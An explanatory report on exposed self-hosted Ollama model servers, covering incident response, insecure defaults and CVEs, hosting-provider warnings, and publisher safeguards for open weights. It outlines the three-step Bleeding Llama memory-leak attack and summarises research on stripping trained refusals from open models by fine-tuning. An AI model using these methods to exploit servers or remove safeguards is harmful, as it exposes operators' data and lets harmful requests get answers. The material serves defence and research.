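Cornelißen recommends isolating the server first, then saving evidence, replacing credentials, checking the Ollama account, rebuilding, and checking connected systems. If two people are available, one can revoke keys while the other saves evidence.

The operator should isolate the server by blocking traffic in both directions, because malware often makes its own outgoing connections. The hosting account's firewall is safer than one on the machine, which an intruder may be able to change. Some firewalls let existing connections continue after a new rule is added, so disconnecting the server from the network is safer still. Switching off the power would erase whatever is in memory.

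To preserve evidence, the operator should copy the model list, the logs and, if possible, the whole disk. `journalctl -u ollama` shows the log of the standard Linux service, and `docker logs ollama` shows a container's log. The operator should copy the container's log before running `docker rm -f ollama`, the command used earlier to close an open container, because that command deletes the log. Nobody should run the unfamiliar model or visit an address in its name.

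The model list matters because the logs may not go back far enough. Some of the markers that Rapid7 found on November 10 dated from June, so they had been there for at least 133 days. An operator who keeps logs for 30 days would have no record of how they arrived, but Ollama's model list shows when each model last changed. A few operators may have seen the June markers and ignored them, and some of the servers may have been decoys, but the markers' age suggests that other operators went months without checking the list, even though it is short.

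The operator should **replace every credential** in the server's settings, environment variables and readable files, including keys the server no longer uses but that still work. They should do this from a clean computer, because malware on the server could capture the new ones too.

If the server was signed in to Ollama's cloud, the operator should revoke its key in the account's settings on Ollama's website and check there for unfamiliar usage. The server identifies itself with a key pair, which on Linux is normally in `/usr/share/ollama/.ollama/`. Someone who stole the private key could probably use it from another machine to run cloud models, upload models and download private ones, even with the server switched off.

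The rebuilt server needs a fresh system, the current version of Ollama and newly downloaded models. Reusing the old Docker volume would bring back whatever the stranger added. The firm should read old settings and scripts before copying them, since one Python file altered by the sentinel could infect the new machine. If the firm trained its own model, it should restore a copy from before the intrusion.

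If the server could search internal documents, the operator should check their database, which may have its own log of who read them. The operator should also look for added or altered documents, because a planted one could mislead staff who later ask the model about its subject.

Under the GDPR, an organisation generally has 72 hours after learning of a personal data breach to tell the regulator, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. It can send an initial report and add details later. If the risk to people is high, it has to tell them too. Whoever handles data protection should therefore hear about a possible breach on the first day, even if the investigation isn't finished.

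### A server found on a Friday evening

Suppose a firm has a test server that runs Ollama, is signed in to the cloud service and can search a database of customer letters. On a Friday in November, a researcher emails to say that the server is open and lists a model called `verif_sys`. The times below are invented, but none would require unusual skill or bad luck.

| Time | With preparations | Without |
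|---|---|---|
| Friday 18:00 | The email alerts the person on call | The email reaches a general inbox that nobody reads at weekends |
| Friday 18:20 | She finds the server in the inventory, disconnects it and tests it from her phone | The server stays open |
| Friday 19:00 | She has copied the disk, model list and logs | – |
| Friday 20:00 | She has revoked the Ollama key, replaced the database password and called the data protection officer | The Ollama key and database password still work |
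| Saturday 13:00 | She has rebuilt the server and is checking the database's log | – |
| Monday 9:00 | Staff use the new server | An employee reads the email but doesn't recognise the address |
| Monday 11:30 | – | He traces the server to a former colleague's hosting account |
| Monday 15:00 | – | The hosting company gives him access, and he disconnects the server |

The prepared firm's server stays open for 20 minutes after the email, and the other firm's for 69 hours. The decoys that Lenhard describes averaged about 1,090 requests a day each. At that rate, the prepared firm's server would receive about 15 requests and the other firm's about 3,100. Most would be harmless scans, but strangers would still have many opportunities to misuse the servers. Within a week of their launch, the 14 decoys were receiving requests from 700 to 1,000 addresses a day.

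Losing a weekend is more serious when a new flaw has just become public. Rapid7's *Human Operators Still Drive Most of Tracked Cyberattacks* reports that attackers take an average of three days to exploit a high-severity flaw. If a flaw in Ollama became public that Friday, the unprepared firm would disconnect its server at about the time attacks typically begin.

If the server had been open since June, however, the extra weekend would add only about 2% to its exposure. The inventory would have helped more in June, when it could have prompted somebody to test the server and read its model list. On the Friday, the preparations mainly spare the firm from working out which keys were at risk while strangers can still use them.

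### The reach of an operator's switch

Even a perfect shut-off applies only to the operator's own servers. An intruder can still use another open server or download the same public weights. LeakIX reports that private, fine-tuned models can sometimes be copied from open servers, so if the server held one, the intruder may have a copy that the operator can't delete.

A commercial platform can withdraw a model from all its users at once. When models are self-hosted, each operator controls the shutdown of their own server, and an operator who runs a server for harmful purposes has no reason to shut it down.

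## What software makers and hosting providers can change for many servers at once

An operator who doesn't know that a server is open won't close it, however good the instructions are. Software makers and hosting providers can act without waiting for the operator to notice. A software maker can change how every later installation behaves, and a hosting provider can block a port on thousands of machines or warn the customers who run them.

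### Four changes a software maker could make

An ordinary Ollama installation accepts only local connections, so the danger begins when the operator opens it to a network. Kandar (2025), in *Disclosure of Critical Vulnerability in Ollama AI Model Server*, complains that Ollama neither restricts access nor warns the operator at that point. Kandar had reported this to CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates the disclosure of software flaws. Ollama could change several things:

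| Change | How it would work | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Warn | Ollama prints a message when it starts on a network address without a login | Nobody may read the log of a server that starts by itself |
| Refuse | Ollama accepts outside connections only if the operator has set a key or deliberately turned the requirement off | Existing setups stop working after an update |
| Generate a key | The installer creates a random key that every program has to send | Users have to copy the key into each program |
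| Update automatically | The server installs security fixes itself | A bad update can break the server or deliver an attacker's code |

A warning is the easiest of these changes to make and breaks nothing, but it works badly in Docker. Ollama has to accept connections from outside its container to be useful, and it can't detect from inside the container whether Docker has published the port to the internet. It would print the same warning on safe and unsafe servers, and operators would learn to ignore it.

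A refusal would protect more people, but it would also cut off every program that now connects without a real key. The disruption may be limited, because many of those programs already send a placeholder key, which Ollama ignores, and operators could replace it with a real one. Programs without a key field would need an update.

The best evidence that defaults matter comes from Open WebUI, which has user accounts by default. Almost none of the copies that Hou and colleagues tested responded without a credential, whereas about one in seven Ollama services did. The programs and the test requests differed in other ways, but a gap this large is hard to explain without the accounts. A default key also has to be different on every installation, unlike LiteLLM's sample master key.

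### Ollama's position and CVE-2025-63389

Users have been asking Ollama for a built-in login since October 2023, according to LeakIX. In September 2024, Ollama's founder turned down working code for one and recommended putting a proxy in front of Ollama "for the time being". That December, the founder explained that operators need different kinds of login, so Ollama concentrates on an interface that other programs can protect. In January 2025, a collaborator answered a similar request by saying that Ollama is an inference engine, a program that runs models, and that it leaves other functions to outside projects.

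There is a reasonable case for this view, because a gateway can encrypt traffic, tell users apart and restrict what each can do, while a single shared key inside Ollama would do none of that. Ollama's developers would also have to maintain the login code and fix its flaws.

LeakIX replies that nobody sets up a gateway. Its data can't show this, because a count of open servers leaves out those behind a working gateway. But the 12,269 open servers it found do show that advising operators to set one up isn't working for many of them. Ollama could accommodate both views by refusing outside connections without a key and letting operators who already have a gateway turn that requirement off. It would not need to manage accounts.

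In December 2025, Ollama's missing login received a CVE number, the standard identifier for a publicly known flaw. The GCVE vulnerability database (2025) lists CVE-2025-63389 as a critical "authentication bypass" in versions up to 0.12.3, although Ollama had no authentication to bypass. *CVE-2025-63389 Public Disclosure*, the discoverer's notice (Cristliu, 2026), gives the same range and names no fixed version.

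Other databases differ on the remedy. Positive Technologies' *PT-2025-52239 · Ollama · Ollama* (2025) recommends a version later than 0.12.3, while Kodem's *CVE-2025-63389* lists versions up to 0.13.5 as affected and gives no fix. According to Ollama's documentation, the local interface still requires no authentication, so an operator who only updates will have a newer server that is just as open. A scanning tool that only compares version numbers may report that server as safe.

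Treating the open configuration as the problem is more useful. *EU's exposed AI infrastructure* notes that the security company Tenable has done so since March 2026, when its scanner began rating unauthenticated access to Ollama 10 out of 10 for severity.

### What happened after three databases changed their defaults

LeakIX expects Ollama to follow Redis, MongoDB and Elasticsearch, three widely used programs for storing or searching data. All three once accepted outsiders' commands without a password and changed after attackers had done a lot of damage.

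Redis introduced "protected mode" in 2016. If the operator has set neither a password nor a specific address to listen on, Redis serves only programs on the same machine and answers other connections with an error message explaining how to allow access. Ollama could refuse connections in a similar way. In 2022, Censys still found about 39,000 Redis services without a password, roughly 11% of the 350,000 or so on the public internet.

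Docker probably accounts for some of the exposed servers. The official Redis container turns protected mode off so that other containers can connect, so an operator who publishes its port has an open database. If Ollama added a similar mode, it would face the same pressure to turn it off in its container, because so many people run Ollama in Docker.

Many MongoDB databases also remained exposed after the company introduced a safer default. Attackers wiped more than 27,000 databases in January 2017, and late that year MongoDB made new installations accept only local connections by default. In July 2020, the news site ZDNet reported that a single attacker had left ransom notes on 22,900 MongoDB databases, about 47% of those reachable online.

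Elasticsearch did not turn on passwords and encryption by default until version 8.0, in 2022. The effect of this change is harder to judge from a simple count of open servers, because many of them may run version 7 or earlier.

These counts come from different scanners, so comparing them before and after the change isn't fair. The programs also gained users, so the share of unsafe installations may have fallen while the number stayed high. A better test would compare versions released before and after the change. Anyone who can reach an Ollama server can look up its version, so researchers could run that comparison within months of a new default.

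Judging by the precedents, a new default protects people who install the program afterwards but doesn't change existing installations until somebody updates them.

### Why old versions persist

Some operators don't update for years. Of the 12,269 servers that LeakIX found in February 2026, about 1,000 (8%) were still vulnerable to Probllama, a flaw that Ollama had fixed in 2024.

The memory-reading flaw from the previous section, CVE-2026-7482, shows how a maker can add to the delay. Cyera's *Bleeding Llama* (2026) explains how an attack works:

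1. The stranger uploads a model file whose header declares a block of, say, a million numbers, although the file contains far fewer.
2. The stranger tells Ollama to create a model from the file and convert the numbers from 16 bits to 32. Ollama trusts the header, reads past the end of the data and copies whatever comes next in memory into the new model. This conversion loses no information, so any text it picks up remains readable.
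3. The stranger has given the model a name that contains a web address, and tells Ollama to publish it. Ollama uploads the model, with the copied memory inside, to that address.

Cyera reported the flaw on February 2, 2026, and Ollama released the fix in version 0.17.1 on February 25. The next day, Cyera warned that users would not realise how urgent the update was unless Ollama labelled it as a security fix. The release notes carried no such label, according to NewMaxx, so an administrator who read them had no particular reason to interrupt a working server.

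Ollama also left Cyera to request a CVE number. MITRE, which runs the numbering system, had not supplied one after nearly two months, so Cyera turned to the company Echo, which assigned one within two days. The entries in GCVE (2026) and NIST's *CVE-2026-7482* (2026), the official US record, both date from May 4. Companies often use tools that check their software against such databases, and for more than nine weeks after the fix, those tools would have had no entry to match.

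Keeping quiet about a security fix to avoid alerting attackers gains a maker little when the program's code is public, because attackers can compare the old and new versions and see what changed. Silence mainly disadvantages operators, who rarely read code.

Cyera's estimate that 300,000 servers were at risk is probably far too high, for reasons given earlier. Cyera also states that Ollama listens on all addresses by default, which is true of the Docker container but not of an ordinary installation. The flaw is still just as serious for any server that was exposed.

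Clear warnings don't reach everyone either. In autumn 2026, GitLab, which makes a platform for software developers, fixed a flaw of the highest severity, and the US government ordered its agencies to install the fix within days. Three weeks after the fix, more than 1,000 GitLab servers were still vulnerable, according to *Media Coverage*, Shadowserver's collection of news about itself. Shadowserver is a non-profit group that scans the internet for security problems.

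Automatic updates would shorten the delay, but they also let the maker's update system install code on every machine. In April 2026, researchers at Striga and Poland's national response team found that the signature check in Ollama's Windows updater did nothing, NewMaxx reports. Together with a second flaw, this could let an attacker install code that ran without the user noticing. The updater also does little for most rented servers, because they use Linux, where an administrator has to install each new version of Ollama. Under Docker, somebody has to fetch a new container.

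A required key would have helped against the memory flaw even on servers that nobody updated, because all three steps of the attack are management requests that a stranger could not have sent without the key. LeakIX points out that as long as Ollama has no login, anyone on the internet can use the next serious flaw too.

### What the EU Cyber Resilience Act requires

The European Union has turned some of these choices into legal duties. Its Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, covers most software and connected devices sold in the EU. Since September 11, 2026, makers have had to report a flaw that attackers are actively exploiting within 24 hours of learning about it, and to send a fuller report within 72 hours. The main duties apply from December 11, 2027. Makers will then have to:

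- ship products with a secure default configuration;
- protect them against unauthorised access, by authentication or other suitable means;
- supply security updates, and install them automatically by default where that is appropriate;
- publish information about the flaws they have fixed.

The last duty would have made the quiet release of version 0.17.1 much harder to defend. Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

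The Act exempts free software unless it is supplied as part of a business. A volunteer project could therefore be exempt, but Ollama probably could not, because the company behind it sells cloud subscriptions through the program.

It is less clear whether the Act will require a login. Ollama could argue that listening only on the local address is already a secure default. A regulator could answer that makers must consider foreseeable uses as well as intended ones, and that thousands of operators have predictably opened the server to a network. The main duties also don't apply to versions already on the market in December 2027 unless the maker substantially changes them, so the oldest and least safe installations will be the last to benefit.

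### Who owns the networks

A hosting provider can act without the operator updating anything, but only on its own network. SentinelLABS sorted the 175,108 addresses it recorded in two ways, and the results differ. It found 56% on fixed-line telecom networks, which include home internet providers, when it sorted by type of network. When it sorted by broader kind of infrastructure, telecom and residential networks accounted for 32% and the largest cloud companies for another 32%.

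The first figure probably overstates the number of homes. Telecom networks also serve offices and data centres, and changing addresses inflate the count of home machines. LeakIX counted servers at a single point in time and found 1,686 on Amazon's networks, 1,004 at Hetzner, 773 at OVH and 634 at Contabo. Together, these four companies hosted a third of the open servers it counted.

Many of the Amazon servers may be decoys, as in the Censys scan. If the other three companies secured all 2,411 of their open Ollama servers, the total would fall by about 20% without any action from Ollama or a government.

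Servers at small independent hosting companies may be more useful to strangers than the average home machine. SentinelLABS found that they stayed online for long periods and often had a model running. Home and telecom machines had more models installed but ran them less often.

SentinelLABS could not identify the type of network for 16% of the hosts by one method and 19% by the other. Those networks may still have registered contacts who can look up the customer, so SentinelLABS goes too far in concluding that nearly a fifth of this infrastructure is anonymous.

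More often, an outsider can see that a server is at Hetzner but not who rents it. *EU's exposed AI infrastructure*, which counted about 7,600 exposed servers in the EU, notes that a student's project and a bank's customer service can look identical from outside. Hetzner has the billing details, so it can at least send the customer a message.

Home computers are harder to reach because no hosting provider can switch them off, but the household's internet provider can send a warning or block a port. SentinelLABS groups small rented servers with homes as places where providers often lack such powers. That seems too pessimistic about the rented servers, because even the cheapest hosting company can disconnect a machine it owns, though it may lack staff with time to do so.

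### Firewalls and ready-made servers

A hosting provider can place a firewall outside the customer's machine, where Docker can't route traffic around it. Amazon does this by default, so a new virtual machine normally accepts no connections from the internet until the customer opens a port. Hetzner and OVH offer similar firewalls but leave customers to set them up. Customers of graphics processor rental markets, such as RunPod and Vast.ai, typically get a container and choose which ports to publish.

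A closed firewall protects people who never meant to publish port 11434, because exposing it then takes a deliberate step. It doesn't help customers who open the port while following a tutorial.

Hosting companies could take the narrower step of blocking only incoming traffic to port 11434 until a customer asks them to open it. They already block outgoing email this way, because spammers used to rent servers in large numbers. The block would not affect a website or a gateway with a login, which normally use port 443. It would miss the roughly one quarter of Ollama servers that Censys found on other ports, and it would annoy the few customers who have good reason to use port 11434.

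Providers also offer templates that set up a server with Ollama already installed. *EU's exposed AI infrastructure* accuses Hetzner, Contabo and OVH of promoting self-hosted models through templates and tutorials without adequate security advice, and considers cloud providers the most immediately accountable party. A provider could easily make its template safer by having Ollama listen only on the local address and putting nginx in front of it with a random password. Since the provider writes the template, this change would not break any existing setup.

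The number of open servers that came from such templates is unknown. The article's sample of 254 servers shows what they were running but not how their owners had installed it. Some owners may have copied Ollama's own Docker command, and a better template would not change that command.

### Who warns the operator

Several organisations already scan the internet and report problems to network owners. When CERT-Bund, a response team at Germany's federal cybersecurity agency (BSI), has evidence of an open service, it automatically emails the abuse contact registered for the service's address range. If the contact is a provider, CERT-Bund asks it to tell the customer. Much of the evidence comes from Shadowserver, which sends test requests to every IPv4 address each day.

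Some providers prepare their customers for these messages. SIM-Networks' *Notifications from CERT-Bund* explains who the sender is and offers help from the company's support staff. This helps because an unexpected email about a security problem looks a lot like a scam.

CERT-Bund warns about many kinds of software. For example, it reported about 2,500 vulnerable management interfaces for VMware's ESXi, a program for running virtual machines, according to heise online's *BSI warns of many vulnerable VMware ESXi servers in the network*. In 2026, Shadowserver began labeling exposed AI hacking tools in its free reports. Neither the BSI's explanation of its reports nor Shadowserver's recent news mentions open model servers. If the daily reports don't yet cover these servers, adding them should be fairly easy, because a single harmless request is enough to identify an Ollama server.

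ThaiCERT, Thailand's national response team, issued a public warning about the memory flaw in May 2026. The warning could reach people who follow security news, but they are probably not the ones with a forgotten test server.

German law requires internet providers to tell their users about disruptions that come from the users' own systems, such as malware infections. An open model server that nobody has yet abused probably doesn't count as a disruption, so the BSI, Germany's federal cybersecurity agency, can only ask the provider to pass on its warning to the user.

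### How many operators act on a warning

*Behind the Curtain* (Stivala, Mrowczynski and colleagues, 2025) reports that earlier notification campaigns typically led to repairs in 20% to 30% of cases. *Effective Notification Campaigns on the Web* (2020) cites studies in which more than half of the emails bounced, because registration records were wrong or standard addresses such as "webmaster" did not exist. Several studies also found that fuller explanations led to more repairs.

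*Snail Mail Beats Email Any Day* (2021) used a control group to test whether warnings caused website owners to fix security mistakes. Some owners were warned by letter or email, and the control group was not warned. Within a month, 4.3% of the unwarned owners had fixed everything, compared with 52.0% of those who received a plain warning. Describing a possible attack did not help overall, as only 45.3% of the owners who received that message fixed the problem.

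Suppose scanners find 10,000 open Ollama servers and somebody sends a warning about each. The table applies the middle of the usual range and the best result from the controlled study to these 10,000 servers.

| | At 25% | At 52% |
|---|---|---|
| Operators who close their server | 2,500 | 5,200 |
| Those who would have done so anyway, at 4.3% | 430 | 430 |
| Servers closed because of the warning | 2,070 | 4,770 |
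| Servers still open | 7,500 | 4,800 |

The lower rate seems more realistic. A website usually lists contact details for its owner, while an Ollama server often has only an IP address, so a warning has to go through the hosting provider, which may not forward it. But closing port 11434 takes a few minutes, less work than many website repairs.

One round of warnings would not be enough in either case, because many of the hosts SentinelLABS recorded appeared only briefly. A daily report like Shadowserver's suits this problem better.

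National response teams may get better results. *Don't Get Hijacked* (2024) describes three rounds of warnings, one of them sent to 168 national teams, about a flaw that lets outsiders change entries in DNS, the system that translates website names into addresses. Owners eventually fixed 53.59% of the vulnerable name servers (the machines that hold those entries) and 97.96% of the vulnerable domains, presumably because a few of the repaired name servers handled many domains. Persuading the largest hosting companies to act could similarly protect many open model servers at once. But the repairs happened over months and the study had no control group, so some of them may have had nothing to do with the warnings.

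Fear of an attack also persuades people to secure exposed devices. After hackers overheated refrigerators in French supermarkets in October 2026, the number of exposed units of one affected controller model fell from over 550 to about 350 within days, according to Shadowserver. Nothing comparable has happened to model servers, and waiting for an attack would be a bad way to get more of them fixed.

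### Why providers rarely go further

Stivala and colleagues interviewed staff at 24 hosting companies and web agencies in eleven countries to find out what happens to warnings after they arrive. Most companies handle warnings routinely and remove phishing pages, malware and illegal material, but they regard the weakness that let an attacker in as the customer's responsibility. Low prices discourage them from doing more, since a customer's fee of a few euros a month doesn't cover an hour of an engineer's time. Several also complained that website owners neglect security.

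By that division, an open model server would be the customer's responsibility until somebody misused it. But the study concentrated on companies that host websites, and a provider that rents out expensive graphics processors has more money per customer to spend on support. If it charges by the hour, though, it may also have a reason to leave the server open, because a stranger's use can keep a machine running that the customer would otherwise have switched off.

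Because few customers fix their servers after a warning alone, providers could block the exposed port when a warning goes unanswered. A provider might scan its own addresses once a week, email each affected customer, and block port 11434 after 14 days without a reply. The customer's website and other programs would keep running, whereas suspending the whole machine would stop them. Customers who want a public server could confirm it with a click. Of the 7,500 servers that stay open in the example, the block would close all those at participating providers except servers on other ports and those whose operators object.

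### Operators who misuse their own servers

These measures do little to stop operators who misuse the models themselves. These operators can turn off the requirement for an access key, install an old version, or keep the port closed so that scans don't find the server. A hosting provider can still cut them off, but it first needs a reason to suspect them.

That reason usually comes from a complaint. If someone writes scam emails on a rented model server but sends them from another company's machines, victims have no cause to complain about the model server. Suspension works better when the same machine also carries out attacks. On November 23, 2026, Shadowserver counted around 4,200 exposed AI hacking frameworks, which are programs that use a model to automate intrusions. Over the previous two weeks, its decoys had recorded more than 10,000 events from just over 80 addresses running such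 tools.

Providers could suspend those 80 or so customers on good evidence. Shadowserver had not seen the other 98% attack its decoys, and some of them may be security professionals with permission to test their clients' systems. A provider that suspended everyone with an exposed framework would punish lawful customers along with criminals.

Investigators can give hosting providers stronger evidence than a scan provides. In October 2026, prosecutors in Brooklyn disrupted 241 web domains and 112 servers used in a cryptocurrency scam, and thanked the hosting company UltaHost, among others, for its help. A similar operation could take down a criminal's model server if the police knew where it was.

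Identity checks would make such a person easier to trace. In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud providers verify the identity of their foreign customers and report those who train certain large AI models. The reporting requirement was based on an executive order that President Trump revoked in January 2025. The identity checks were based on a 2021 order, but the department had not issued a final rule by that January.

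Even a final rule would have limited reach. It would not bind companies such as Hetzner and OVH on their European networks, and a criminal could use stolen identity documents or an intermediary to rent a server. The small models on most open servers can also run on a home gaming computer, so identity checks are more likely to inconvenience someone who needs many large processors at once.

Providers have good reasons not to read what their customers' models write, even though they could catch more misuse that way. Many people run their own model so that no outside company sees their prompts. A provider would have to search the memory or disks of rented machines, or break the encryption on their traffic, and it would see the medical and business records of thousands of innocent customers. EU law also forbids governments from imposing a general duty on hosting companies to monitor what they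 store or transmit.

Checking for an open port is far less intrusive, because the provider sends the same request any stranger could send and learns only that a model server accepts requests from the public internet. Providers can therefore use such scans to protect careless customers, but will seldom find criminals who take precautions.

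## What model publishers can build into or attach to open weights

A publisher of open weights cannot remotely shut down a downloaded model, because the model runs without contacting anyone. The usual file formats, safetensors and GGUF, hold numbers and settings rather than a program that could check for the publisher's permission, and the operator chooses the program that reads the file.

Deleting the original doesn't help much either. In April 2024, a Microsoft research team published a language model called WizardLM-2 and withdrew it within about a day because the team had skipped a toxicity test the company required. Other people had already copied the files, which they put back online, and Ollama's library later offered the model.

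*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) points out that a corrected version of a model helps only if the people who use the old one choose to replace it. Publishers can't force them to, so they have to act before release or attach conditions to the download. The guide is unusual because one of its two sponsors, the Chinese company Z.AI, itself publishes some of the most capable open weights.

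### Licences and gated downloads

A licence reduces openness the least, since the file stays free to copy, but many licences set no limits on use. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* examined 500 leading models and found that 61.4% had permissive open-source licences of this kind, such as Apache 2.0. Another 17.8% had custom licences that included a use policy, and Google's Gemma models (3.4%) had a separate use policy.

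Some custom licences are meant to bind later users too. *The BigCode Project Governance Card* (2023) describes one, for a code-writing model, that requires anyone who shares a modified version to pass on the same or similar restrictions. However, Tse and colleagues note that restrictions often disappear when people upload modified versions. Somebody who downloads such a copy may never have agreed to the original terms. The publisher might still claim copyright, but *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) finds no consensus on whether ordinary open-source licence terms can govern weights.

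A gated download lets the publisher find out who takes the first copy. On Hugging Face, a publisher can require people to log in, give their details and accept the terms, and can approve each request by hand. It can refuse someone or block later downloads, but it can't recall a file that has already been downloaded. The gate also covers only one source. Meta gates its Llama models on Hugging Face, but anyone can download many of them from Ollama's library without an account.

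In the best-known test of gating, Meta offered its first LLaMA model in February 2023 only to researchers who applied. Within about a week, somebody posted the weights on the message board 4chan. Meta sent takedown requests to websites that hosted the files or tools for downloading them, but copies kept circulating.

Enforcing limits on use is harder still. In November 2024, Reuters reported that Chinese researchers with military links had built an intelligence tool on an early Llama model. Meta replied that its terms prohibited this, but it had no technical means of stopping them. Court cases testing such terms are hard to find.

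Licences influence companies that have lawyers and customers. A publisher could require anyone who runs its model on a public address to check users' credentials, and a careful firm would probably comply. But a hobbyist who sets Ollama to listen on 0.0.0.0 is unlikely to read the licence, and a stranger who finds the server never sees it.

### Guard models and safe settings

Publishers can also release safety tools, such as guard models, with the weights. Tse and colleagues acknowledge that anyone with the weights can leave the guard out, but argue that guards can still help prevent accidental misuse, deter unskilled misusers and give developers a starting point.

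Publishers might do more to prevent exposed servers by putting safe settings in the commands they provide. Many include a command for starting the model in vLLM on its download page, and operators copy it. That command could make the server listen only on 127.0.0.1 and require an API key. The change would take little effort, and operators could still choose other settings.

A few publishers could reach many operators this way, since three model families dominate the exposed servers. SentinelLABS argues that thousands of operators now control how models run but depend on a handful of labs. The change would not reach most Ollama users, however, because they install models by name. An Ollama model package can't set the server's address or require a login.

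### Refusals, and how long they last

Refusals trained into a model still work on a server with no other protection, as long as strangers can only send prompts. On an open Ollama server, though, a stranger can often install another model that doesn't refuse.

In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested how well refusals survive when someone who holds the weights trains the model further or edits it. They tried nine kinds of tampering on 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters, including five that other researchers had hardened. For each combination of model and tampering method, they searched for the settings that produced the most harmful answers without lowering the model's score on a test of general ability by more than 10%. They rated answers from 0 to 1 by how fully and convincingly the model complied with harmful requests.

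Every model scored above 0.74 under at least one attack. The most resistant hardened version, made with a method called TAR, lowered the worst score by 0.12. But before any attack, it scored about 0.18 on the general test, compared with 0.45 for the ordinary version. A publisher would struggle to find users for a model that had lost so much ability.

Hossain and colleagues also applied seven hardening methods themselves, and none withstood the full set of attacks. Some did much better against a deliberately weak attack. Booster, for example, reduced the harmfulness score of an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model from 0.56 to 0.07. This difference may explain why developers of such methods report better results than outsiders find.

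In a smaller set of tests, models with 32 and 70 billion parameters were about as easy to alter as those with 8 billion. According to the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), removing the safeguards from one of the most capable Chinese open-weight models costs a few thousand dollars in computing.

Tse and colleagues describe how one skilled team can strip a model's safeguards and publish the result for people with no special skill to download. Operators can also weaken refusals by accident. Hossain and colleagues found that training models on harmless material made them more likely to answer harmful requests.

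### Filtering the training data

A publisher can try to keep a model from learning dangerous knowledge, rather than teach it to withhold that knowledge. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), models seem to acquire most of their core knowledge in pretraining, the long first phase in which they learn to predict text.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested this by training models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, on 550 billion tokens each. They used biology relevant to weapons as the subject to remove:

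1. A program searched every document for terms from a list drawn up with the help of a language model. It let through the roughly 92% that contained fewer than two of them.
2. The strictest version of the filter discarded all the rest. A milder version used a small classifier, in the last phase of training, to reread the flagged documents and restore those that looked harmless.
3. The researchers compared the resulting models with one trained on everything, using questions about biology that experts consider related to weapons but not dangerous in themselves.

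The filtered models did much worse than unfiltered ones on questions about the missing subject and about as well on unrelated subjects. Filtering with the classifier used less than 1% of the computing needed for training. The filtered models remained substantially resistant to learning the missing subject during 10,000 steps of further training on about 305 million tokens, whereas further training had undone earlier safeguards within a few hundred steps.

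That is a large improvement, but the attack took only 17 hours on two data-centre processors, which would cost around $100 at a few dollars an hour each. A determined group could spend far more, and the experiment doesn't show how long the resistance would last.

The filtered models could also answer the questions when the researchers put a relevant scientific abstract in the prompt. A second safeguard, circuit breaking, disrupts the model's processing of a chosen subject and helped prevent this. No combination of safeguards held up when the model was both trained further and given relevant documents. O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can find the right documents may not need the model much. A model could still help that person understand them, however.

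In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) used medicine as a harmless substitute for a dangerous subject and removed the fifth of the training text most related to medicine. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they added one step that made the model worse at predicting some of the removed text. They then measured how much medical text an attacker would need to train the model on before it predicted medical papers as well as a model trained on unfiltered text. The table gives the results for their largest models, which had about 1 billion parameters.

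| Safeguard | Medical text needed to undo it |
|---|---|
| Filtering documents | 0.10 million tokens |
| Filtering, then training the finished model to forget | 0.15 million |
| Filtering individual tokens | 0.23 million |
| Filtering documents, with suppression during pretraining | 2.09 million |

Suppression multiplied the attacker's work by about 20, and its advantage grew with model size. It also removed some knowledge of biology, the most closely related subject that the researchers wanted to keep. But the attacker still needed only about 0.01% as much text to undo the protection as the roughly 20 billion tokens used to train the model.

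This experiment and the one in *Deep Ignorance* measured different things, so these figures can't be compared directly with its 305 million tokens, though they look far worse. A model can probably get better at predicting medical papers just by picking up their vocabulary and style, without learning enough to answer hard questions.

Some publishers of biology models already filter their training data. According to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), the data for Evo 2, a model of DNA, leaves out viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals and plants. Filtering suits specialised knowledge found in a small share of documents. It can do little to prevent phishing, because a model that can write polite business emails can also write one in a bank's name.

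### Fingerprints

A fingerprint helps show which model a server is running, and a watermark helps show which model produced a text, but neither prevents anyone from using a model.

*OML* (Cheng, Contente and colleagues, 2024) describes one way to fingerprint a model. The publisher writes a secret list of unusual questions, each with a particular reply, and trains the model to give those replies, mixing in ordinary training material so that the model keeps its other abilities. To check whether a suspicious server is running the model, the publisher sends it a few of the secret questions. An unrelated model would be very unlikely to give the matching replies. In tests on a model with about 7 billion parameters, the researchers could insert roughly 1,000 question-and-reply pairs with little loss of accuracy.

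Operators often train a model further for their own purposes, so a fingerprint has to survive that training. Two newer papers report better survival than Cheng and colleagues did. *The Shape of Ownership* (2026) replaces secret questions with a characteristic way of answering across a whole subject. *Prompt2Fingerprint* (2026) uses a program that generates the changes to the weights from a written description, which avoids training each fingerprint separately.

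| Method | What the researchers did to the marked models | How many fingerprints survived |
|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | Further training on general instructions | At least about half, with up to 2,000 inserted |
| *Prompt2Fingerprint* | Further training on general or medical conversations | Nearly all in models with 3 and 7 billion parameters, somewhat fewer in smaller ones |
| *The Shape of Ownership* | 19 kinds of test on each of three models, including further training | 57 of 57 |

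The people who invented each fingerprint also chose its tests, and someone who knows the method may find a better way to remove it.

A fingerprint could expose a reseller who offers a small Llama model as `gpt-4o`, if Meta had marked the model before release. A fingerprint normally identifies the model, not the person running it. A publisher could give each approved downloader a differently marked copy, but the mark would identify only the first person who leaked that copy. The recipient of a scam email can't use a fingerprint because they have the text but no access to the model that wrote it.

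### Watermarks in the text

A text watermark is meant for that situation. A method that John Kirchenbauer and colleagues published in 2023 works as follows:

1. Before the model picks each token, the program uses the previous token and a secret key to divide the vocabulary into a "green" half and a "red" half.
2. It slightly raises the scores of the green tokens, so the model chooses them more often when several words would do.
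3. Someone with the key can later recreate the lists and count the green tokens in a text, without needing the model.

About half the tokens in ordinary text will be green by chance. If a text has *T* tokens, of which *g* are green, the checker calculates how far the count is from chance:

```
z = (g − T/2) / √(T/4)
```

A 200-token email with 140 green tokens has a *z* of about 5.7. Chance alone would produce a count that high less than once in 100 million texts. A very short text can't give such a clear result, and paraphrasing the email weakens the signal.

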